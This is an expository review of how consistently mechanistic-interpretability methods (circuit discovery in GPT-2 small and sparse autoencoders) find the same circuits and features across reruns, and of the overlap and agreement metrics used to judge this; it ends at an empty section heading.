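# Stability of discovered circuits and features across runs, seeds and settings

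## Circuits, features and the procedures that find them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. Researchers look mainly for circuits and features. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that they claim carries out a given task, such as working out which of two people a sentence is about. A feature is a direction in the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that represents something, such as a language, a sentiment or a repeated name.

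Finding a network's circuits or features requires a search procedure, and every such procedure involves some random choices and many deliberate ones. A discovery run is one complete execution of a procedure on a fixed, trained network. Two runs on the same network can return different circuits or features. The stability of a finding is how consistently repeated runs return it.

### The network as a graph

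Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP block (a multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of this architecture that later circuit work builds on. Every head and every MLP block takes its input from a shared vector, the residual stream, and adds its output back into it. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's embedding and everything that earlier components have added.

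Because the stream is a sum, the input to a later component splits into one term for each earlier component, and an analyst can change one term while leaving the others alone. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges connect one component's output to a later component's input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. This count exactly matches a graph in which each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine the positions the head attends to, and a value, which supplies the content it moves. If each head has a single input instead, the same network has 11,611 edges, so the number of edges to search depends on how the analyst draws the graph.

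### A running example

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". This task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to predict whichever of the two names has appeared only once. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured success mainly by the logit difference, which in this example is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw score a network assigns to a candidate next token before converting scores into probabilities. The logit difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

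To find the parts responsible, an analyst needs to compare the clean prompt with a corrupted one that keeps its form but lacks the information that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues fill the same template with three unrelated names. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Hanna and colleagues change only the repeated name, which would give "When John and Mary went to the store, Sally bought flowers for" and leaves John and Mary about equally likely. Both corruptions are sensible, but the three-name version removes the identities of John and Mary along with the repetition, while the one-name swap removes only the repetition.

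Wang and colleagues manually identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Broadly, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use that signal to steer the last group, the name movers, away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name to the output. The circuit also contains two unusual kinds of head: a few that push the output away from the correct answer, and backup name movers, which contribute little until an experimenter disables the ordinary name movers and then copy the name in their place.

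### Circuit discovery in four steps

Automated methods replace most of this handwork with a pipeline: score the edges, average the scores, select some edges, test the result.

Scoring rests on ablation, which means replacing an internal activation with another value to see what the output loses. When the other value comes from a run on a different prompt, the technique is activation patching. The analyst runs the network on the corrupted prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the clean prompt with a single edge overwritten by its stored value. Everything downstream of that edge recomputes as usual. For one pair of prompts, the score that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, assign to an edge $e$ comes to

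$$S(e, x, x_{\text{corr}}) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt, $x_{\text{corr}}$ the corrupted one, $M_e$ the value on the edge when the network runs on a given prompt, and $Y$ the output metric. It is the patched run minus the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean run and 2.9 with one edge patched. That edge scores −0.6, and an edge that does nothing for the task scores about zero.

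This kind of score applies to one pair of prompts, but a circuit is supposed to explain behaviour on the whole task. The analyst therefore uses a sample to estimate the mean score over all the prompts the task could contain. Hanna and colleagues use 1,000 generated IOI sentences. The seed of the prompt generator (the number that fixes its random choices) determines which names and templates end up in the sample, so the estimate depends partly on chance.

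The analyst selects a subgraph using the 32,491 average scores, keeping either every edge whose score exceeds a threshold or the top $k$ edges. Rankings normally use the absolute value of the score so that the circuit can include components like the heads that push against the correct answer in IOI. Hanna and colleagues point out that ranking by signed score would produce a circuit that performs better on the task but omits such components, and so would misdescribe how the network behaves. They also report that a greedy search over the scored edges yields more faithful circuits than taking the top $k$.

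Faithfulness, the subject of the last step, is how closely the circuit reproduces the full network's behaviour when the analyst ablates everything outside it. In the version of Hanna and colleagues, the network runs on the clean prompt, but each node $v$ receives the input

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1 - i_e)\, z'_u$$

with $i_e = 1$ for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, $z_u$ the output of node $u$ in the current run, and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit then reaches a score of $m$ on the task metric, and the whole network scores $b$ on clean prompts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, its normalised faithfulness is $(m-b')/(b-b')$. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the whole network. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, roughly 325 to 650 in GPT-2 small, that recover at least 85% of performance.

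Without the size limit, the whole network would count as a perfectly faithful circuit. Wang and colleagues add two tests: completeness (the circuit contains all the nodes that the network uses for the task) and minimality (it contains no irrelevant ones). They report that their 26-head circuit fails the hardest of these tests.

### ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG

Exact scoring takes two forward passes per edge per sample, according to Méloux and colleagues, or about 65 million passes for GPT-2 small and 1,000 prompts. The three methods that recur in work on stability deal with this computational load differently.

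ACDC, or Automatic Circuit DisCovery, comes from Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, and it merges scoring with selection. It starts from the full graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time, substitutes the corrupted value, and checks how far the output has moved. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions that equals zero when they coincide, averaged over the prompts. With $H$ for what remains of the graph at that moment, ACDC deletes the edge from $w$ to $v$ for good if

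$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{w \to v\}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise keeps it. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a span of years with a later year, this procedure kept 68 of about 32,000 edges.

The test compares against $H$, the partly pruned graph, so whether an edge is kept depends on what the run has already deleted. If either of two heads can do a certain job alone, ACDC deletes the one it tests first, because the other can still do the job, and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues list the order of testing among the method's settings, and it affected the results in one of their experiments.

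Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids running the interventions at all. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of patching an edge from the slope of the metric $L$ at the clean activation:

$$\Delta_e L = (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

The estimate is the change that patching would make to the activation, multiplied by how fast the metric responds to small changes in that activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge at once, so 1,000 prompt pairs require about 3,000 passes. Syed and colleagues then average each edge's estimates over the pairs, sort the edges by the absolute value of the average and keep the top $k$.

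EAP's weakness is that it extrapolates a straight line from a single point. Syed and colleagues compared its estimates with true patching effects on a task of completing Python docstrings in a small model. They found only a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$), although EAP did well at recovering the circuits that people had found by hand. The estimate fails altogether where the metric is flat at the clean prompt. For example, KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero and every edge would score zero.

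Hanna and colleagues designed EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) to fix this. They take the slope at several points on the straight line between the corrupted prompt's embeddings and the clean prompt's, average the slopes, and multiply the average by the same activation difference as before. Five points are enough in practice. In theory, the method takes several times as long as EAP. It works with KL divergence, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on the six tasks they tried, though exact patching scores still did better in some cases.

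### Training a sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons often respond in unrelated contexts, which makes them poor units of explanation. If the meaningful units, called features, are instead directions that span multiple neurons, there may be many more features than neurons. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, for example, decomposes a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to reconstruct activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The analyst first picks a site in the language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) lists the residual stream, the MLP sublayer and the attention sublayer as options. The analyst then runs a large body of text through the model and trains the SAE on the activations at that site. The language model's own weights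 stay frozen, as *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) specifies.

For an activation vector $x$, the standard design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The first equation is the encoder. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, one learned unit of the SAE. Each latent has an encoder direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) that detects a pattern. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a latent is either off or positively active. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the decoder directions (the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$) of the active latents, each scaled by its value in $z$. In the IOI example, one would hope to find a latent that is active on the second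 "John" and means something like "this name has come up before". Researchers use latents as stand-ins for features, but a given latent may not correspond to anything the model uses.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction loss. The other term is the L1 penalty, the summed size of the active latents, which pushes most latents to zero. The analyst chooses $\lambda$, which sets the balance between the two terms. Gao and colleagues argue that the penalty only approximates the goal of having few active latents, and that it also shrinks latents that should be active. Their alternative, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the others to zero, so the main loss needs only the reconstruction term.

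Dictionary size, the number of latents $n$, is another free choice. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. Large dictionaries tend to have many dead latents, which never activate. In their tests, up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% in the 16-million-latent SAE by adding an auxiliary loss and initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent initially detects the direction it writes.

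Those starting directions are random, and the seed determines them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) change only the seed between runs, so their SAEs see the same data in the same order. The starting point can still matter because the loss is not convex. It has many local optima, which are dictionaries that no small adjustment would improve, and training settles into one of them.

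A low loss also doesn't guarantee meaningful latents. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input. It could reconstruct every activation perfectly by using a separate latent for each, but an analyst would learn nothing from it.

### What the analyst chooses

Both procedures leave most details to the researcher. Miller and colleagues reduce the design of an ablation to six choices, and no two of the seven earlier circuit studies they compared made all six the same way. The table adds the choices that come before and after the ablation. One of these comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes tests that keep only the selected edges from tests that keep every outgoing edge of a selected source node.

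| Choice in circuit discovery | Options in use |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Templates, number of prompts, seed of the generator |
| Corrupted prompts | Three new names; one changed name |
| Output metric | Logit difference, probability difference, KL divergence |
| Granularity of the graph | Whole heads and MLP blocks; separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; SAE latents |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
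| Replacement value | Value on another prompt, mean, zero, random noise |
| Token positions | All, or specified ones |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore a corrupted one |
| Set to ablate in testing | The circuit, or everything outside it |
| Score estimator | Exact patching, EAP, EAP-IG (and the number of interpolation points) |
| Aggregation over prompts | Mean or sum, median |
| Selection | Threshold, top $k$, greedy search; signed or absolute scores; order of testing in ACDC |
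| Level of the faithfulness test | Selected edges only, or all outgoing edges of their source nodes |

| Choice in SAE training | Options in use |
|---|---|
| Site | Layer; residual stream, MLP or attention output |
| Data | Text corpus, number of tokens, order, length of context |
| Preprocessing | Centring and scaling of the activations |
| Architecture | ReLU with L1 penalty, TopK, Gated and others |
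| Sparsity level | $\lambda$ or $k$ |
| Dictionary size | Thousands to millions of latents |
| Initialisation | Seed for the starting weights; whether the encoder starts as the decoder's transpose |
| Optimisation | Learning rate, auxiliary loss against dead latents, stopping point |

These are decisions about the search, and the network doesn't determine any of them. Researchers still tend to present the results as facts about the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues note the habit of referring to "the IOI circuit" in the singular. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that SAEs could list all of a model's features, which might let someone verify that the model will never lie.

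When two runs on the same network give different results, the cause may be sampling noise, which more prompts would reduce. The network may have redundant parts, as with the backup name movers, so that either circuit can produce the same answer. The analysts may have unknowingly asked different questions by ablating with different values. Or several explanations may meet the standards for a good one however much data there is, which is a failure of identifiability. The disagreement alone doesn't show which of these is the cause.

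## What it means for two runs to agree

To say whether two discovery runs agree, an analyst has to decide what may differ between them and how to measure the overlap in their results. Two circuits can look closely related on one measure and almost unrelated on another. Disagreement between runs can come from a fault in the method, but it is also normal when the differences between the runs change the question being studied.

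### Three kinds of rerun

Méloux and colleagues treat circuit discovery as statistical estimation, and their notation helps to separate the cases. For each edge $e$, the target is the population average $\mu_e$, the mean of the patching score $S$ over the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of all prompt pairs the task could contain. The average over a sample only estimates $\mu_e$.

In a repeat, the analyst gives the prompt generator a new seed and changes nothing else. The true $\mu_e$ is the same in both runs, so any disagreement comes from the random sampling of prompts, and the estimated averages converge as the number of prompts grows. When new prompts are hard to get, the analyst can approximate a repeat with the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all.

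Now suppose the analyst keeps the prompts but changes the estimator from exact patching to EAP. Both methods estimate the same $\mu_e$, but EAP extrapolates from a slope, so it may err in the same direction across prompts, and adding more prompts won't remove that bias. When the two methods disagree, exact patching is clearly the one to trust, because it computes the score as defined, while EAP approximates it.

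Changing the question changes $\mu_e$ itself. If the analyst replaces an edge's activation with its mean over the dataset instead of its value on a corrupted prompt, $S$ measures a different effect. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues corrupt prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings. They observe that a larger amplitude means "changing the experimental question", from which components matter for small deviations to which matter for large ones. Two circuits found under such different settings can differ and both be right. Miller and colleagues go further and treat the ablation as part of what defines the task.

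SAE training fits this scheme less neatly. The target is the dictionary with the lowest expected loss, and a run with new starting weights is a repeat. But the loss has many local optima, so disagreement between repeats needn't shrink as the training data grows. Changing the learning rate changes the estimator, since the loss stays the same. A different dictionary size changes the question, because 4,000 latents have to describe the activations more coarsely than 16 million do.

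Some reruns are hard to classify as either repeating an analysis or changing its question. ACDC's testing order is formally a setting, but an analyst with no reason to prefer one order should treat runs with different orders as repeats. Replacing the L1 penalty with TopK changes the question if the goal is to minimise the L1 loss. If the goal is accurate reconstruction from a few active latents, as Gao and colleagues see it, the two are alternative methods for the same goal.

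The word "seed" also means different things in different papers. Paulo and Belrose use it for an SAE's starting weights, but in *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a large study of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, the seed only determines which prompts are sampled.

### Reproducibility, replicability, robustness and stability

Other fields also have names for kinds of reruns, but they classify them differently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report from the NeurIPS conference, sorts them by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. A result is reproducible if it holds with the same data and analysis, replicable if it holds with new data, robust if it holds with a new analysis of the same data, and generalisable if it holds when both change. Usage varies, and the Association for Computing Machinery at one point swapped its definitions of reproducibility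 and replicability to match other sciences, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023).

Under the NeurIPS scheme, a circuit is replicable if it survives fresh prompts. It is robust if it survives a switch from exact patching to EAP, or from corrupted-prompt values to mean activations. The scheme therefore groups changes of estimator (the first switch) with changes of question (the second), although a disagreement means something different in each case.

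Retraining an SAE from new starting weights doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. The data and code are the same, which suggests reproducibility, but people who test reproducibility usually want the same number back and would fix the seed to get it. One theoretical definition of replicability, used in *Stability is Stable* (2023), requires that two executions with the same random choices but different samples very probably return an identical answer. In their SAE experiment, Paulo and Belrose instead hold the sample fixed and vary the random choices, so a training method could pass either test and fail the other.

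Run-to-run stability is agreement between repeats. Cross-setting robustness is agreement between runs that differ in something the analyst chose, and anyone reporting it always needs to note whether that choice changed the estimator or the question.

The closest idea in statistics is Bin Yu's stability principle. *Stability* (Yu, 2013) argues that scientific results should at the very least survive "reasonable" perturbations of the data and the model. Its main example resembles circuit discovery. Yu's group built sparse models that predict brain-scan signals from the films a person is watching, and wanted to know which visual features drive each small region of the brain. The standard procedure, which tunes the sparsity for predictive accuracy, predicted well but didn't select features reliably enough to interpret. Tuning for stability as well removed 60% of the selected features and reduced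 predictive performance by only 1.3%. Most of the original features therefore contributed little to prediction, and interpreting them would have been wasted effort. A faithful circuit may also contain edges that contribute little.

Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, break a stability analysis into a target, a set of perturbations and a metric. They require each perturbation to be justified by knowledge of the subject and of how the data arose. Perturbations can include random starting values, rival algorithms, and even different translations of a scientific question into a data problem. In their example, a biologist wants to know which molecules regulate a gene. She could measure what binds to the DNA near the gene, or track how the gene's activity varies with candidate regulators. She hopes both methods will lead to the same biological conclusion.

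Switching to mean ablation changes what the run measures, so the new run can't test the claim that a certain 400 edges have the largest patching effects. It can still test the broader claim that a small group of heads in GPT-2 small copies the remaining name to the output, because a broader claim has to hold across more kinds of rerun.

Yu and Kumbier also screen out models that predict badly before they measure stability. The equivalent for circuits is to screen out unfaithful ones. Otherwise, differences between faithful and unfaithful circuits get counted as instability in the mechanism.

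### A doubtful case: the reworded prompt

Suppose the second run replaces "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "John and Mary were at the store, and John bought flowers for". Méloux and colleagues classify paraphrasing as a data-related factor, a shift in the distribution of prompts, while Mahale classifies prompt wording as an analytic choice, along with the ablation and the output metric.

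Either is defensible, because the answer depends on $\mathcal{D}$, and few studies define $\mathcal{D}$ exactly. If the task is to predict the name that has occurred once in any English sentence, the reworded prompt belongs to $\mathcal{D}$ as much as the original does, so a circuit that disappears under rewording was a poor estimate from a narrow sample. If the task is to complete the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues, the reworded prompt comes from a different distribution, and $\mu_e$ itself may differ there.

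In practice, a rerun on new prompts counts as a repeat if the first run's prompt generator could have produced them. Otherwise, it tests how far the circuit generalizes beyond the prompts used to find it, and a failure doesn't show that the original estimate was noisy.

### Counting shared edges

Every edge in a network keeps its identity from run to run, so comparing two circuits structurally means comparing two lists. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either:

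$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two 200-edge circuits that share 100 edges have 300 distinct edges between them, so their index is 0.33, even though each contains half of the other. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean pairwise index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Two 200-edge circuits would need to share about 178 edges to reach that value.

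Containment is a more lenient measure. It divides the number of shared edges by the size of the smaller circuit.

| Circuit sizes (edges) | Edges in common | Jaccard index | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 200 and 200 | 80 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 100 and 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 200 and 200, at random | about 1 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

A Jaccard index of 0.25 can describe two circuits of equal size that differ in most of their edges, or a small circuit that lies wholly inside one four times its size. The second pair may not conflict, since one analyst may have stopped pruning earlier. The index can never exceed the ratio of the smaller circuit's size to the larger circuit's size.

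This limit matters in practice because circuits found with the same threshold can differ in size. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one ACDC threshold per model on a copying task, and prompts made of rarer words gave systematically larger circuits. Moving to the next threshold up or down in their series changed circuit size by a factor of about two to three. At those ratios, the Jaccard index can be at most about 0.33 to 0.5, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one.

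Chance overlap depends on size as well. If two circuits each contain $k$ edges drawn at random from a graph of $N$, they share $k^2/N$ edges on average, which gives a Jaccard index of roughly

$$\frac{k}{2N - k}$$

Two random sets of 200 edges, drawn from 32,491, would share 1.2 edges on average and have a Jaccard index of about 0.003. This chance level rises to 0.008 for sets of 500 edges and 0.18 for sets of 10,000. It also depends on how the analyst defines the graph. Two random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small's 144 would score about 0.10, which is some thirty times the chance level for 200-edge circuits.

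Two circuits can easily agree more than chance predicts. Across the settings Mahale tried, the average pair of circuits scored 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for the median circuit size, but Mahale comments that this isn't evidence of much. Randomly chosen edges will mostly fail to connect the input to the output, so they are a weak baseline. Any search with a mild preference for edges that affect the task should score higher.

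Circuit size also reversed a conclusion in Mahale's study. The study turned each circuit into a short standardised statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act. The statement gives the circuit's size class and whether most of it lies in early, middle or late layers. The flip rate is the probability that two circuits from different settings lead to different statements. Pooled over all sizes, the flip rate was 0.73 for discovered circuits and 0.68 for random circuits of matching sizes, which made discovered circuits look less consistent than random ones.

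This is because a random circuit with 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 heads and MLP blocks, so all such circuits lead to the same statement and never flip. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, with 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random ones.

Even that result is an average over circuit sizes. By the study's counts, just over half of the equal-size pairs consist of 10-edge circuits, and at that size discovered circuits flip less often than random ones (0.45 against 0.73). Between 500 and 2,000 edges, discovered circuits flip more often, because almost all random circuits of that size lead to the same statement. It is safest to fix the number of edges and report agreement at several sizes.

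If a network uses more edges for rare words than for common ones, fixing both circuits at 200 edges hides the difference. Fixing the size also doesn't correct another weakness of the Jaccard index, which gives the same weight to an edge that carries half of the effect as to one that barely passed the cut-off. Two runs may agree on every strong edge and differ only near the cut-off, and Méloux and colleagues concede that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core.

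### Comparing what circuits do

Two circuits with few edges in common may still give the same answers. To check, an analyst runs each circuit on the same prompts, ablating everything outside it, and marks each answer right or wrong. On IOI, "right" could mean that the network gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". Per-example functional agreement is the share of prompts on which both circuits get the same mark.

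This number needs a correction for chance. Suppose each circuit is right on 60% of prompts, and whether one is right has no bearing on whether the other is. They are both right on 36% of prompts and both wrong on 16%, so they agree on 52% despite having nothing in common. Jacob Cohen proposed the standard correction in 1960 for two people sorting the same material into categories, as *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to right and wrong answers when they compared image classifiers with people. For accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$ and observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$,

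$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1 - p_i)(1 - p_j), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The two circuits above have $\kappa = 0$. If they agreed on 76% of prompts instead of the 52% expected by chance, kappa would be $(0.76 - 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5$.

Raw agreement mostly reflects accuracy. As *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, two independent observers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of items. In Mahale's circuits, raw agreement rose from 0.52 among the smallest circuits to 0.92 as accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.95, while kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. Across all sizes combined, raw agreement was 0.60 and kappa was 0.015.

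Mahale concludes that the circuits are functionally uncorrelated and can't be versions of one mechanism. The evidence doesn't fully support this at either end of the accuracy range. Geirhos and colleagues advise using kappa only where accuracy is neither perfect nor at chance level. A circuit that chooses correctly between two names 51% of the time isn't doing the task, and two circuits that are both guessing share no function for kappa to detect. The smallest circuits make up a third of Mahale's sample. At 95% accuracy, few errors remain, so kappa depends on a small number of prompts.

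*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that a mismatch in accuracy also restricts the values kappa can take, much as size affects the Jaccard index. Suppose one circuit is right on 60% of prompts and another on 90%, and the better one fails only where the weaker one also fails. This is the most that two circuits with those accuracies can agree, but they still differ on 30% of prompts, and kappa is only 0.29. If exactly one circuit is right on every prompt, kappa is zero however accurate the other is. If both are, kappa is undefined.

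Two circuits can have a high kappa and still work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting algorithms that always produce the same output by different steps. Agreement on outputs is necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a method.

### Matching the latents of two SAEs

Latents, unlike edges, have no fixed identity across runs. Latent 512 in one SAE has no special relation to latent 512 in another, because shuffling a trained SAE's latents gives the same dictionary in a different order. Any comparison of two SAEs therefore begins by pairing up their latents.

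The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A pair of latents has two cosine similarities, one between their encoder directions and one between their decoder directions.

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) gives 0.035 as their average absolute cosine in 512 dimensions. A matched pair needs a stricter baseline, because the match is the best of many candidates. In a dictionary of 16,384 random directions, the closest one to any given latent would have an absolute cosine of about 0.18 with it.

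Two ways of matching latents between SAEs are common. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent with the most similar latent in the other SAE, so several latents can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each latent in at most one pair and maximizes the total similarity across pairs, which the Hungarian algorithm does efficiently.

Take two tiny SAEs. The first has latents $a_1$ and $a_2$, the second has $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the cosines are:

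| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| $a_2$ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, for an average of 0.85, and leaves $b_2$ unmatched. One-to-one matching instead pairs $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, because that totals 1.1, while pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ totals only 1.0. The average falls to 0.55, and the best single match in the table, at 0.9, isn't used. This kind of conflict arises when one SAE has two latents for something that the other covers with one.

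The choice between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching seems to matter less in real SAEs. Paulo and Belrose tried both and found that most latents got the same similarity either way. They prefer one-to-one matching in principle, because nearest-neighbour matching can give a good score to an SAE that covers only part of the other's dictionary.

### From similarities to a verdict

Paulo and Belrose count a latent as shared if the encoder matching and the decoder matching give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By this rule, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents when trained from different starting weights on the same MLP of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each SAE had 32,768 latents.

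A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, which is a loose standard for "the same direction". Paulo and Belrose defend this cut-off by arguing that the similarities form two clusters, one high and one low, so any cut-off between them misclassifies few latents. In an SAE without a clear gap between clusters, the fraction of latents counted as shared would depend heavily on the cut-off.

Some independent evidence supports a cut-off around 0.7. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model describe what each latent in a pair responds to, then rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. The top group is too wide to show whether 0.7 is a better cut-off than 0.6 or 0.9.

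Song and colleagues prefer a measure with no threshold, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with $n$ decoder directions each, $a_i$ and $b_j$,

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n} \max_{M} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} \frac{|\langle a_i, b_j \rangle|}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. It is the average absolute cosine under the best pairing. The general version also accepts dictionaries of different sizes, in which case it scores as many pairs as the smaller one has latents and ignores the rest. It then behaves like containment, so a small dictionary inside a large one can get a perfect score.

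The formula is questionable in two ways. It ignores the encoder, so two latents that write the same direction count as a match even if they respond to different patterns. It also takes absolute values, so it treats opposite directions as equivalent. That convention comes from independent component analysis, where a component's sign is arbitrary. In a ReLU SAE, a latent can only add a positive amount of its direction, so the opposite direction would belong to a different latent.

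PW-MCC and the shared fraction both compare latents one pair at a time, so they do not detect when two groups of latents span the same subspace with different individual directions.

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and call it high consistency. Paulo and Belrose report 42% of latents shared on the same language model and conclude that SAEs learn different features. Part of the gap comes from the SAEs themselves, since Song and colleagues used a different site, half as many latents, and, for each architecture, the training settings with the highest PW-MCC. But the difference in measures alone could produce such a gap. If a third of the pairs matched perfectly and the other two thirds had cosines just under 0.7, the mean would be about 0.80, but only a third of the latents would pass the decoder test. Those latents could still fail the encoder test.

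In the SAEs of Song and colleagues, 83% of matched pairs had a decoder cosine above 0.58. But about 1,300 of the 16,383 pairs were below 0.34, which the average doesn't show.

Jedryszek and Crook applied several measures to the same SAEs, which makes the conflict easy to see. They trained small SAEs directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with three seeds for the starting weights. They added a penalty on the size of the SAE's weights, either the sum of absolute values (L1) or the sum of squares (L2). The three rows below share the same initialisation scheme and decoder constraint.

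| Weight penalty | Mean best decoder cosine | Best decoder cosine above 0.7 | Shared by encoder and decoder | Shared, live latents only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 48% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| L1 | 0.55 | 52% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| L2 | 0.39 | 43% | 12.5% | 22.5% |

Without a penalty, almost half of the latents have a close decoder match in another run, but fewer than 2% are shared when the encoders have to match too. The L2 penalty makes the SAEs less stable than no penalty by either decoder measure. But it makes them about seven times as stable by the share of all latents that match on both encoder and decoder, and the most stable of the three by the share of live latents that do. A latent counts as live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1 with each other. The L2 penalty probably lowers the decoder averages by leaving many latents too weak to have a meaningful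 direction. Those latents belong in the denominator if the analyst wants to know how reproducible the whole dictionary is, rather than only the part still in use.

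## Circuits found from resampled data and reworded prompts

The mildest way to rerun a circuit search is to change only the prompts, keeping the task and every other setting the same. Méloux and colleagues did this with GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer Meta model with about a billion parameters) and the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun) and Greater-Than (completing a span of years with a later year).

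### How much an edge's score varies between prompts

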